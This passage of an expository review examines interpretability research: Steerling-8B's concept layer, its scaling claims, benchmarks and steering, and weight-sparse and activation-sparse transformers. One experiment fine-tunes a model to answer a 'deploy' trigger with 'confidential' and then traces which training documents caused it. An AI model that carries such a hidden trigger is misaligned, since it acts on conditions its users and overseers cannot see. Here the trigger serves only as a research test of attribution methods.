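| Next word | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next word, with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
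| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.6 percent in the ordinary diffusion models and by 4.9 percent in those with concepts. If these rates held, the models with concepts would eventually overtake the others, but Madsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the smallest model with concepts. Because the concept library has a fixed size, the concept layer holds about 89 percent of that model's parameters. The model therefore performs much worse than it should for its compute, which makes the fitted curve steeper.

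The paper describes the tax as a small, fixed offset, but the exponents don't really support this. Their intervals don't overlap, so the gap changes with compute. In the tested range it shrinks, as expected when the layer takes up less and less of the model. The fits can't show how much of the tax would remain in a very large model. The estimates in the last column are also suspicious, because the loss that remains with unlimited resources should depend on the text, not on whether the model has a concept layer.

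The compute budgets for the small models with concepts run from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 31, although Madsen and colleagues say that the study covers three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest of these budgets.

The forecast for Steerling-8B was nevertheless fairly good. It used a formula that treats the number of parameters *P* and the amount of training text *D* separately:

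*L*(*P*, *D*) = *L*∞ + *A*/*P*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, and the other constants, including a separate α, come from the small models. The formula predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72, so the model gives the right word about 10 percent less probability, on average, than predicted. Extending the simpler scaling law in a straight line would have given 2.25. The test is not fully controlled, because Steerling-8B learned from a different mixture of texts than the small models.

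A good forecast shows that the loss is predictable, but it doesn't show what the concept layer costs at this size. The direct way to find out would be to train an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters on the same text. Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling-8B with models from other developers, on seven benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

| Model | Training compute | Average score |
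|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that Steerling-8B scores within about 10 percent of these models on average and ahead of those trained with comparable compute. The average is correct, but the second claim omits LLaDA, which used about as much compute as Llama 2 and scores ten points higher than Steerling-8B. LLaDA is arguably the best comparison in the table because it is also a diffusion model.

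Steerling-8B's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scores 44 there, against 13 and 17 for the other two, and without this benchmark both would be slightly ahead. The difference may be due more to the mathematics in the training text than to the concept layer. The other models all date from 2023 to early 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how a concept layer would affect a current frontier model.

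The gap is wider between the instruction-tuned versions. Steerling-8B averages 33.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 54.7 for LLaDA and 55.4 for Llama 3. Differences in the developers' instruction tuning could explain this, but it is still a reason for caution about the 10 percent figure.

### Whether interpretability improves with scale

Two of the four interpretability measures are training losses calculated on new text. The concept loss measures how well the model detects labelled concepts, and the independence loss measures how much the known and unknown concepts overlap. The third measure is the concept share, the part of each word's score that comes from concepts instead of the residual. For the fourth, a language model rates how well each known concept's name matches the words that the concept promotes most, on a scale from 1 to 5.

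All four measures improved with compute in the small models, in both the next-word and the diffusion family. Madsen and colleagues fitted each with a curve of the form

*m*(*C*) = *e* ± *A* × *C*^(−β)

where *e* is the limit that the measure approaches and β determines how fast it gets there. They also made a second set of forecasts that treat model size and training text separately. The table shows the results for diffusion models, with 90 percent intervals for the limit.

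| Measure | β | Limit *e* | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and text | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.054 | 0 (0 to 0.002) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 0.217 | 0 (0 to 3.69) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept share (at most 1) | 0.134 | 1 (0.85 to 1) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Match with names (at most 5) | 0.349 | 3.92 (3.79 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

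Three of the forecasts were close. For independence, Steerling-8B did better than the forecast based on compute but much worse than the one based on size and text, even though the second method had fitted the small models better. In *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws*, Guide Labs mentions only the favourable comparison.

Among the small models, compute alone explained 49 to 75 percent of the variation in the four measures, and model size and amount of training text together explained 62 to 94 percent. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and at separating known concepts from unknown ones, while more training text mainly improved how well concepts matched names. Therefore, no single split of a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text is best for all four measures.

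The intervals for the limits matter more for the company's argument because, for every measure, they extend to about the level that Steerling-8B has reached. The small models' results are therefore compatible with steady improvement up to the maximum, but also with almost no improvement beyond 8 billion parameters.

Steerling-8B's training history also complicates the claim. The independence loss stayed low for two thirds of the main training run, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. The match with names peaked near 4 in the first third of the run and then declined, although more text was supposed to improve it. Only the concept share clearly improved, rising from 0.62 to 0.85.

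Madsen and colleagues blame the training schedule for the rise in the independence loss. Late in the run, most of the words in each text were blank, and the model relied more on its own estimates of the concepts. Tests on smaller models had not revealed the problem. A second, shorter phase, called mid-training, lowered the independence loss from 1.91 to 1.55, but training the model to follow instructions then raised it to 2.86, worse than either forecast. The scaling laws don't include the schedule or the type of training, which can evidently matter as much as scale.

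The concept loss is a weak measure because it is an average over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. Passages in the company's held-out sample had about eight labels each. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a concept loss of about 0.0023, hardly worse than Steerling-8B's 0.002.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model's release, gives better evidence that the model detects concepts. It reports that when one passage has a concept and another doesn't, the model gives the first a higher value for that concept about 96 percent of the time. But Ismail and colleagues had used the same kind of measure on earlier models and found that it stayed flat as the models grew. Whether larger models detect concepts better therefore seems to depend on how one measures detection.

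All four measures could miss leakage. A "sports" concept that also encodes gender could have a low concept loss, promote words like "match" and "goal", and overlap very little with the unknown concepts. A more direct test would be to take passages with the same label and check whether a concept's exact value predicts something its name doesn't mention.

### How much runs through the named concepts

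After mid-training, the concept share is 87.6 percent. This figure combines the known and unknown concepts:

share = (|*K*| + |*U*|) / (|*K*| + |*U*| + |*R*|)

Here *K*, *U* and *R* are the contributions of the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual to a word's score. The share is 87.5 percent whether they are 6, 1 and 1 points or 1, 6 and 1 points, but in the second case most of the score comes from concepts that nobody labelled. Madsen and colleagues give only the combined figure, so it is unclear how much of the output comes from known concepts. The weights are public, so other researchers can measure *K* and *U* separately.

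The two kinds of concepts aren't equally easy to interpret. In Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, known concepts mostly score between 0.35 and 0.45 on a measure of coherence, and unknown ones mostly between 0.20 and 0.30. The two ranges overlap considerably once outliers are included, and the difference was smaller when a language model rated the concepts on other criteria. Still, an unknown concept is like a feature from a sparse autoencoder in that somebody has to work out its meaning after training.

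A large share also doesn't prove that a part of the model affects which words it produces. If the known concepts added ten points to the score of every word in the vocabulary, their share would be large, but the model would produce the same words without them. Removing a part and seeing what changes is more informative. When Guide Labs removed the residual from the trained model, scores on several benchmarks fell only slightly. Removing the unknown concepts as well would show how much the model can do with the known concepts alone.

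### Steering before and after mid-training

If a concept is part of a model's computation, changing the concept should change the output. To steer Steerling-8B, a user picks a concept, and the software adds that concept's direction to the hidden states in the later layers of the transformer. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated how strongly each concept appeared in the resulting text and how well the text read, both from 0 to 2.

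| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering before mid-training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Before mid-training, steering brought out the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it lowered quality considerably. About a third of the less frequent concepts stayed inactive however strongly the researchers steered. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the absence of steering in the model's training. The concept layer had given every concept a direction, but this alone didn't teach the rest of the model to respond to it.

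Mid-training used another 150 billion word pieces of text and included four short phases of steering practice, for which the company labelled individual words instead of whole passages. The software added a concept's direction at the words that expressed it, and two extra losses trained the model to activate the concept and to predict words typical of it. In a separate comparison, steering practice mainly improved the quality of steered text, which rose from 0.99 to 1.14. The concept score rose only from 1.21 to 1.24, and benchmark results changed little.

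After the full mid-training, steering scored higher on both ratings than before. It still produced worse text than prompting did, and the two methods had about the same combined score. The ratings are averages, so steering may still fail for some of the rarer concepts.

Other changes in mid-training were meant to make the explanations cleaner. The model had to rely on its own estimates instead of true labels, as it does in normal use. Training also dropped the residual in 30 percent of cases instead of 10, which pushed more of the prediction into the concepts. The company also returned to less aggressive blanking and added mathematics and code to the training data. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen by about a quarter from its peak during the main run. In mid-training it rose from 30 to 46 percent, and the GSM8K score rose from 14 to 44 percent.

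So many things changed at once that it is hard to say which change improved the interpretability measures. The gains were modest except in independence. The concept share rose from 85.1 to 87.6 percent and the match with names from 3.73 to 3.77, even though steering practice now directly rewarded the model for linking concepts with typical words.

### An outside test and a basic objection

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether changing the values of Steerling-8B's concepts can correct its mistakes. They gave the model 400 medical cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a drug interaction or a risk of suicide. Among the 200 cases that a physician had written for the test, the model missed 85 hazards and recognised 47. For each type of hazard, they set the 20 most closely associated concepts to high values typical of the hazards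 that the model had recognised. This corrected 19 of the 85 misses but made 24 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Switching the same concepts off corrected 17 misses and made 25 correct answers wrong, although one would expect it to make the model miss more hazards. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, so the choice of concepts made no clear difference.

This is a bad result for concept editing, but the test was hard to pass. Steerling-8B flagged 35 percent of the hazards and 30 percent of the harmless cases, so it could barely tell them apart even before editing. Its answers also seem to have been randomly sampled, in which case some would have changed without any edit. The researchers set activations directly, whereas the model was trained with directions added in earlier layers.

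Basu and colleagues' explanation for the failure is also doubtful. They found that 99.92 percent of the activations were below 0.01 and concluded that the concepts contribute very little. But the remaining 0.08 percent of 33,732 concepts is about 27, close to the 32 that the design allows at each position, and these could have a large effect. They also describe the library as medical, although only about 8 percent of its concepts concern medicine.

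Basu and colleagues had more success with a post-hoc method in Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model without built-in concepts. They calculated the average difference between its internal states when it recognised hazards and when it missed them, then added that difference to push it towards recognising them. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 misses and made only 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. The two models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison of methods, but the result shows that built-in concepts don't guarantee better control.

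A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* makes the more basic objection that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. Each concept does contribute directly to a word's score, but the transformer computes the hidden state before the concept layer divides it into three parts. With the residual included, these parts add up to the original state, so the trained model gives every word the same score as it would if the state went straight to the output. The hidden state may already favour "vote" for some other reason, and the concept "state elections" may be active only because it is associated with that word.

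Madsen and colleagues don't claim to rule this out, because their guarantee covers only specified questions about the output and not the transformer that computes the concepts. They therefore describe Steerling-8B as "not a fully transparent model". The guarantee doesn't fully cover their own steering method either, because that method changes earlier layers and its effects pass through more of the transformer before reaching the concept layer.

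Two methods give some information about the earlier steps. The model learned to handle blanked-out words during training, so researchers can estimate how much each input word mattered by comparing it with a blank. The software can also find training passages that resemble the output, but the resemblance doesn't prove that those passages influenced it. Neither method shows how the transformer gets from the input words to "state elections". Understanding those steps requires the usual post-hoc tools or a design, such as weight sparsity, that also restricts them.

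## Sparse language models and what their transparency costs

Weight sparsity restricts every step of a language model's computation, including the steps that a concept layer leaves opaque. OpenAI's weight-sparse models contain circuits that a person can follow connection by connection, but only for simple tasks, and they need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary models. Limiting the number of active features instead of the number of weights takes much less compute, about 8 times that of ordinary training for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but it reveals less.

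### Superposition

Language models seem to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in their hidden state, so the concepts can't all have their own number. According to the superposition hypothesis, each concept instead has a direction, a pattern across many of the numbers, and these directions overlap.

Two numbers can store three concepts in this way. For example, three arrows of length 1 on a sheet of paper, at 120 degrees to each other, can represent "hot", "occupied" and "expensive power". If only "hot" is active, the state has a value of 1 along the "hot" arrow and −0.5 along the other two, and a neuron that ignores negative values removes the false readings. If two concepts are active, each has a value of only 0.5. If all three are active, the arrows cancel out, and the state is the same as when none is active. The scheme therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur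 together, as is true of most concepts in text.

Larger states have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) constructs more than four million directions in a state with 2,048 numbers. No two of them overlap by more than 0.045, where 0 means at right angles and 1 means identical.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested whether superposition could explain neurons that do several unrelated things, by deliberately producing such neurons. They first trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. All 20 neurons they inspected by hand had one clear meaning, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. They then trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate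 one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the smaller layer drew 80 percent of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One neuron in the smaller layer combined body parts, verbs that follow "they", and time expressions that follow "upon", among other things. This shows that compressing a sparse layer into a smaller one mixes its neurons together, but not that this is how neurons in ordinary models come to do several unrelated things.

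Leo Gao, lead author on OpenAI's paper, distinguishes three kinds of sparsity in a post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means each feature is active only occasionally, as in the model trained on children's stories. Circuit sparsity means most features have no connection to most others. Weight sparsity, the kind in OpenAI's models, guarantees circuit sparsity if one treats the model's own neurons and channels as the features.

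Weight sparsity discourages superposition because reading a superposed concept takes many weights. If a concept is spread over 20 numbers in the hidden state, every neuron that uses it needs 20 weights to read it, compared with one if the concept has its own number. An ordinary model has enough weights to spread concepts out this way, but a model that may keep only a few of them doesn't.

### Training with one weight in a thousand

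Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models similar to GPT-2, the company's 2019 language model, on Python code. After every training step, the software keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough. All the weights may be nonzero at the start, and the share allowed usually falls over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The software also limits activations, but less strictly, allowing 1 in 4 to be nonzero.

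The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python uses different syntax to add to each.

For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it alone. They describe a circuit as nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number of the hidden state. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. The search, called pruning, gives every node an on-off switch and minimises

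task loss + λ × number of nodes left on

where λ sets the price of a node. The switches are crisp, so the gradient comes from the same kind of straight-through estimator that SYMPOL uses for its trees. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over ordinary code. The standard target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers switched off only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed, so the circuits seem necessary as well as sufficient.

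### Closing quotes and counting brackets

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps. In the first layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks of either kind. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

An attention head in a later layer performs the second step. It compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position, and copies information, called the value, mostly from the positions that match best. Here the query is nearly constant, the key is the first neuron's signal and the value is the second neuron's. Suppose the match is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other positions. The head then gives the opening mark *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + 9), or 94 percent, of its attention. If the value there is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head copies 0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines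 which mark the model uses to close the string.

The four main parts of this circuit (two neurons, a channel for queries and keys, and a channel for values) have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit just by following the weights, without knowing the task in advance.

The circuit that counts brackets is harder to isolate. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets. A second attention head then applies a threshold and makes the model output two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers used this explanation to find another way to fool the model. When they put an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list, the model closed the list with two brackets instead of one.

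In a simplified drawing, this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers left 11 attention channels and 48 neurons out of the description, and these have another 1,217 connections. They also removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled two values to compensate. They think it would be difficult to trace this circuit without examples of the task. They are also doubtful about tracing the circuit that stores a variable's type, whose channels have 100 connections.

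The team chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day to interpret. When Gao and colleagues announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as those for the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. Those circuits would presumably have many more parts than two neurons and two attention channels. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of even its small sparse models remain uninterpreted.

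### What happens when the models grow

Gao and colleagues found that enlarging a network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves its predictions of code and makes its circuits smaller. The larger network has more possible places for the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them. Allowing more nonzero weights in a network of fixed size improves prediction but makes the circuits larger.

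A capable model presumably needs more of both, but Gao and colleagues say it is hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. More training data doesn't help either, because it generally makes the circuits larger even as it improves prediction. Guide Labs expects the opposite for its concept layers.

Circuit size is also only one measure of readability. The researchers tried to reduce every node in a circuit to two values, so that a reader would only need to know whether it was on or off. This worked better in models with more nonzero weights, although those models had larger circuits. So a change that makes circuits smaller may make their nodes harder to describe. Some nodes have meaningful values that don't fit into two categories, such as one in the bracket circuit that distinguishes between no list, a list and a list within a list.

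The speeds of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, show why Gao and colleagues don't expect a sparse frontier model. The H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply full blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. The fast units handle blocks of up to 128 by 256 numbers. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, only about 33 of the 32,768 entries in a block that size are useful. The slower units can skip the zeros, and in the researchers' tests they were faster when less than 1 percent of the weights were nonzero, but that still doesn't make up the difference. Chips can also speed up networks with two zeros in every group of four weights, but by at most a factor of two.

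Greater sparsity also doesn't much reduce the computation in each training step, because the software calculates a gradient for every weight, including those that are zero, to decide which to keep. Gao and colleagues think they can reduce many of these inefficiencies, for example by preventing neurons from becoming permanently inactive. But they argue that even a chip designed for sparse networks could never match the efficiency of chips that multiply full blocks of numbers, because it would need extra space for wiring that could send any number to any location.

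### Bridges to ordinary models

Bridges connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one before each attention layer and each layer of neurons. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the ordinary model's state into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

The sparse model and the bridges train together. One part of the loss measures how accurately the bridges translate. Another penalizes differences between the ordinary model's predictions and those of hybrid runs, in which the text passes through the first few layers of one model, crosses a bridge and continues in the other. Two connected four-layer models have eight points at which a run could switch between them, and so 256 possible mixtures, but training uses only those that switch once.

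The researchers tested the bridges on two tasks. In the first, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They then changed one channel in the sparse model as if the mark had been single. When they carried this change over a bridge to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second task, they tried to make "return True" look like "while True", which must end in a colon. The ordinary model became more likely to write the colon, but the effect was weaker.

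The two results are encouraging, but they show only that the channels correspond well enough for an edit to work. The ordinary model may still compute the answer by a different route. Bridges also don't remove the drawbacks of sparsity, because the sparse model has to reproduce whatever behaviour researchers want to explain.

### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuits

Pruning can produce a circuit that works but that the full model doesn't use. Jacob Drori reports evidence of this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication done in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories, and the sparse ones had between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights. The main result mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two pronoun tasks. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two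 of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

Drori then gave the pruning method a nonsense task. The normal task was to continue a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would have learned this from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 percent accurate. The normal task needed about 10 nodes. The nonsense circuit's larger size is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes would still look like a small, tidy explanation.

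The number of possible circuits may help to explain this. A network with 10,000 nodes, for example, has more than 10⁸⁷ different sets of 30 nodes. Pruning searches for a set that gives the desired answer when all other nodes are switched off. With so many sets, one may exist even if the full network does not give that answer.

Some nodes also changed their role. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one. Another detected questions in the pruned model, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head that normally focuses on the name spread its attention evenly over the sentence. The circuit still worked because the values the head copied were close to zero everywhere except at the name.

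Unfaithful circuits can also make wrong predictions. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. If the two people always have opposite genders, a circuit can predict the pronoun either from the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Drori pruned a model 100 times on such sentences, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits used only the second name, so they failed when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81 percent of those cases right, so it can't have relied on that shortcut.

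A pruned circuit can look better than it is because the model's final rescaling brings the hidden state to a standard size. Suppose a state has a component of 1 that favours the right word and unrelated components with a total size of 10. After rescaling to length 1, the useful component is about 0.1. If pruning reduces the useful component to 0.1 but shrinks the rest to 0.1 as well, rescaling raises the useful component to about 0.7. The circuit then seems to do the task very well, though it contains only a tenth of the original signal. When Drori kept the scale fixed at the full model's value, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so fixing the scale isn't a complete solution.

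Drori stresses that these results show problems with the pruning method but provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The distinction is fair, but the claim that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller also depends on pruning. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a more faithful method.

The replication also differs from the original in an important way, because Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of freezing them at their average. He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes even for matching a pronoun to a name. One commenter was surprised that zero gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite.

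Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits are not fully faithful. Causal scrubbing is a stricter standard that requires unimportant nodes to be replaceable with any value they have on ordinary text, not just their average. In early tests, this standard was much harder to satisfy. Their best evidence of faithfulness is probably the bracket circuit, because it correctly predicted new mistakes in the full, unpruned model. A circuit that was just an artifact of pruning would be unlikely to do that. But this is evidence for one explanation that researchers checked by hand, not for the circuits in all 20 tasks.

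Another commenter had seen similar problems in a different method and proposed a tougher test. After pruning selects a circuit's nodes, an adversary chooses which of the other nodes to switch off to maximize the loss. The circuit then can't depend on a convenient combination of switched-off nodes. The adversary has to make the same choice for a whole batch of examples, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in individual examples.

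A third commenter compared pruning to searching through scrap metal for a usable screw, and said that finding one wouldn't prove that real screws have no purpose. The commenter based this on earlier research in which small parts of random networks learned well after further training. When somebody pointed out that pruning can find working circuits in random networks without that training, the commenter conceded the point.

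### Features computed from an index

Mack and colleagues introduced the ParityTransformer, which uses activation sparsity. Before each layer of neurons, it converts the hidden state into a short list of active features and rebuilds the state from that list. The neurons receive only the rebuilt state, so the features are part of the computation. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is added after training and may find features that the model does not use.

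Such a bottleneck normally needs a lot of memory, because each feature's direction is a long list of numbers. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, storing the directions for every layer would bring the total to 4.5 billion. The ParityTransformer instead computes a direction from the feature's index whenever it needs one:

direction(*i*) = signs(*M* × bits(*i*)) / √*d*

Here bits(*i*) is the index in binary, *d* is the size of the hidden state and *M* is a small fixed table of zeros and ones. Each row of *M* selects some of the bits. The corresponding entry of the direction is positive if an even number of those bits are 1, and negative otherwise.

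For example, let *d* be 4 and the rows of *M* be 100, 010, 101 and 011. Feature 5 is 101 in binary. The four rows select one, zero, two and one of its 1s, so the signs are −, +, + and −, and the direction is (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Feature 6 is 110, which gives −0.5 in every place. The two directions are at right angles. Mack and colleagues prove that the overlap stays small for every pair when they use a larger table based on error-correcting codes, a construction that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 suggested.

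These directions have no meaning before training. The researchers hypothesize that almost any set of nearly perpendicular directions will work, because the network will learn to assign useful concepts to them if it can use only a few at a time. The main models have more than 32,000 features, 48 of which are active for each word piece.

The model searches a hierarchy of features to avoid comparing the hidden state with every one. Each top-level feature is a single number in the hidden state. The model picks the 16 strongest of these, then considers only the features linked to them. A three-level version has more than 130,000 features but checks at most about 13,000 of them.

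The extra cost has two sources. The ParityTransformer needs more training text to predict as well as an ordinary model, and each piece of text takes longer to process:

| Model size | Extra training text | Extra time per word piece | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million parameters | 9.4× | 1.47× | about 14× |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7× | 1.22× | about 8× |

Mack and colleagues give a range of 8 to 14 times for the larger model, but by these measurements 14 applies to the smaller one. The lower multiple at the larger size is encouraging, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained on only 3 billion word pieces, far fewer than usual, and the ParityTransformer needed 20 billion to match it. These results don't show how much text it would need to match a fully trained ordinary model.

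Most of the remaining overhead comes from slower learning, since the calculations themselves take only 22 percent longer at the larger size. With a standard bottleneck that uses stored directions, each token would take more than three times as long to process.

### How useful the parity features are

Mack and colleagues compared the ParityTransformer's features with those of sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary models. The ParityTransformer did better than both types of autoencoder on sparse probing, which measures how well a few features can detect a known property of a text. It also showed almost no feature absorption, a common fault in which a general feature fails to activate on cases covered by a more specific one. For instance, a feature for words beginning with "s" might stay inactive for "short" because another feature already represents that word. Someone who trusted the general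 feature's description would then be wrong about some of the most obvious cases.

But the autoencoders did better when a language model had to describe each feature and predict from the description where it would be active, which matters if people are to read the features. However, these scores are weak evidence of faithfulness, because autoencoders can score about as well on random networks as on trained ones.

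To test steering, the researchers chose 100 broad concepts, such as religion and war, and had a language model rate how far the text shifted towards each one. The ParityTransformer scored about 0.23 out of 2, compared with about 0.18 for the ordinary model with an autoencoder, so both methods had little effect on average. The ParityTransformer's text also stayed more fluent as the steering got stronger, possibly because later bottlenecks discard parts of the change that don't fit any strong feature. However, the researchers steered each model in the way that worked best for it, which meant every layer for the ParityTransformer and only one for the ordinary model.

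The results were clearer when the researchers changed up to four features to make the model switch its answer, for example from "he" to "she". On all three tasks, the ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than the autoencoders. Its advantage was smallest on a task that depends mainly on attention, which the bottlenecks don't cover. In early experiments, placing bottlenecks before the attention layers made the features harder to interpret, so how the model moves information between words remains opaque.

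The features may also help to trace behaviour to its source. After fine-tuning a smaller ParityTransformer to respond to "deploy" with "confidential", the researchers searched for 100 documents containing this pair among 12,800 others. The built-in features worked about as well as those of autoencoders, which had to be trained separately for each layer. With either method, though, most of the documents retrieved were not among the 100.

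### Cheaper sparsity and a comparison of costs

Korznikov and colleagues' model of children's stories is another example of activation sparsity. When a language model described this model's neurons and predicted their activity, the predictions were right 87 percent of the time. For the neurons of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, they were right 61 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced the sparse model's prediction almost completely, and the median circuit had 12.

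The researchers trained 35 versions to see how much wider a layer has to be to make up for having fewer active neurons. They fitted the loss with

loss = 1.696 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

where *M* is the layer's width relative to the hidden state and *K* the number of neurons active at once. By this formula, going from 64 active neurons to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide. Compared with an ordinary model, in which any number of neurons can be active, the main model needed layers 8 times as wide for the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues see this as a possible path to larger interpretable models, but the evidence comes from five-layer models with a hidden state of 256 numbers, and they note that the neurons mostly represent simple things such as syntax and characters' moods.

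Researchers can also try to make a finished model sparse. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix *W* with a product of two sparse matrices:

*W* ≈ *A* × *B*

Each unit between *A* and *B* reads from only a few inputs and writes to only a few outputs, so a person can trace its connections. When the researchers replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in the smallest GPT-2, the errors added up, and the loss was 3.90. Adjusting the remaining weights lowered it to 3.44, about the same as for a weight-sparse model they had trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million word pieces of text, less than 1 percent of the 2.9 billion used for the sparse model. This doesn't include the text OpenAI originally used to train GPT-2, but that training doesn't have to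 be repeated for a model that already exists.

The result is much less sparse than OpenAI's models. It has 26.8 million nonzero weights, nearly a third as many as the original matrices, while only 1 in 1,000 weights in OpenAI's models is nonzero. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices. The resulting circuits had fewer connections than those from other post-hoc methods. Drori's criticism may apply less to their circuits, because Yan and colleagues rank units by estimated importance instead of searching for whatever combination gives the lowest loss.

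The table compares these methods with the concept layer in Steerling-8B. The penalty for adding this layer is small in the company's smaller models but has not been measured directly at full size.

| Method | Largest test | Extra cost | What becomes transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept layer (Steerling-8B) | 8 billion parameters | Apparently small | How concepts affect the scores of words |
| Parity features (Mack and colleagues) | 1.3 billion parameters | About 8 times the training compute | Which features enter each layer of neurons |
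| Few active neurons (Korznikov and colleagues) | 5 layers | Layers 8 times as wide | What single neurons respond to, and small circuits of them |
| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute, in training and use | Single connections, and complete circuits for simple tasks |
| Sparse factors (Yan and colleagues) | All matrices of the smallest GPT-2 | 20.6 million word pieces of text, after ordinary training | Connections in an approximate copy of the model |

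The figures measure slightly different things, but methods that expose more of the computation generally have higher overhead. Weight sparsity has the highest, and is still the only method here that produces a whole model with few enough connections to follow. It can also make it possible to explain individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* finds readable descriptions for up to 20 to 30 percent of the high-impact nonzero weights in sparse models, compared with at most 3 percent in ordinary ones.

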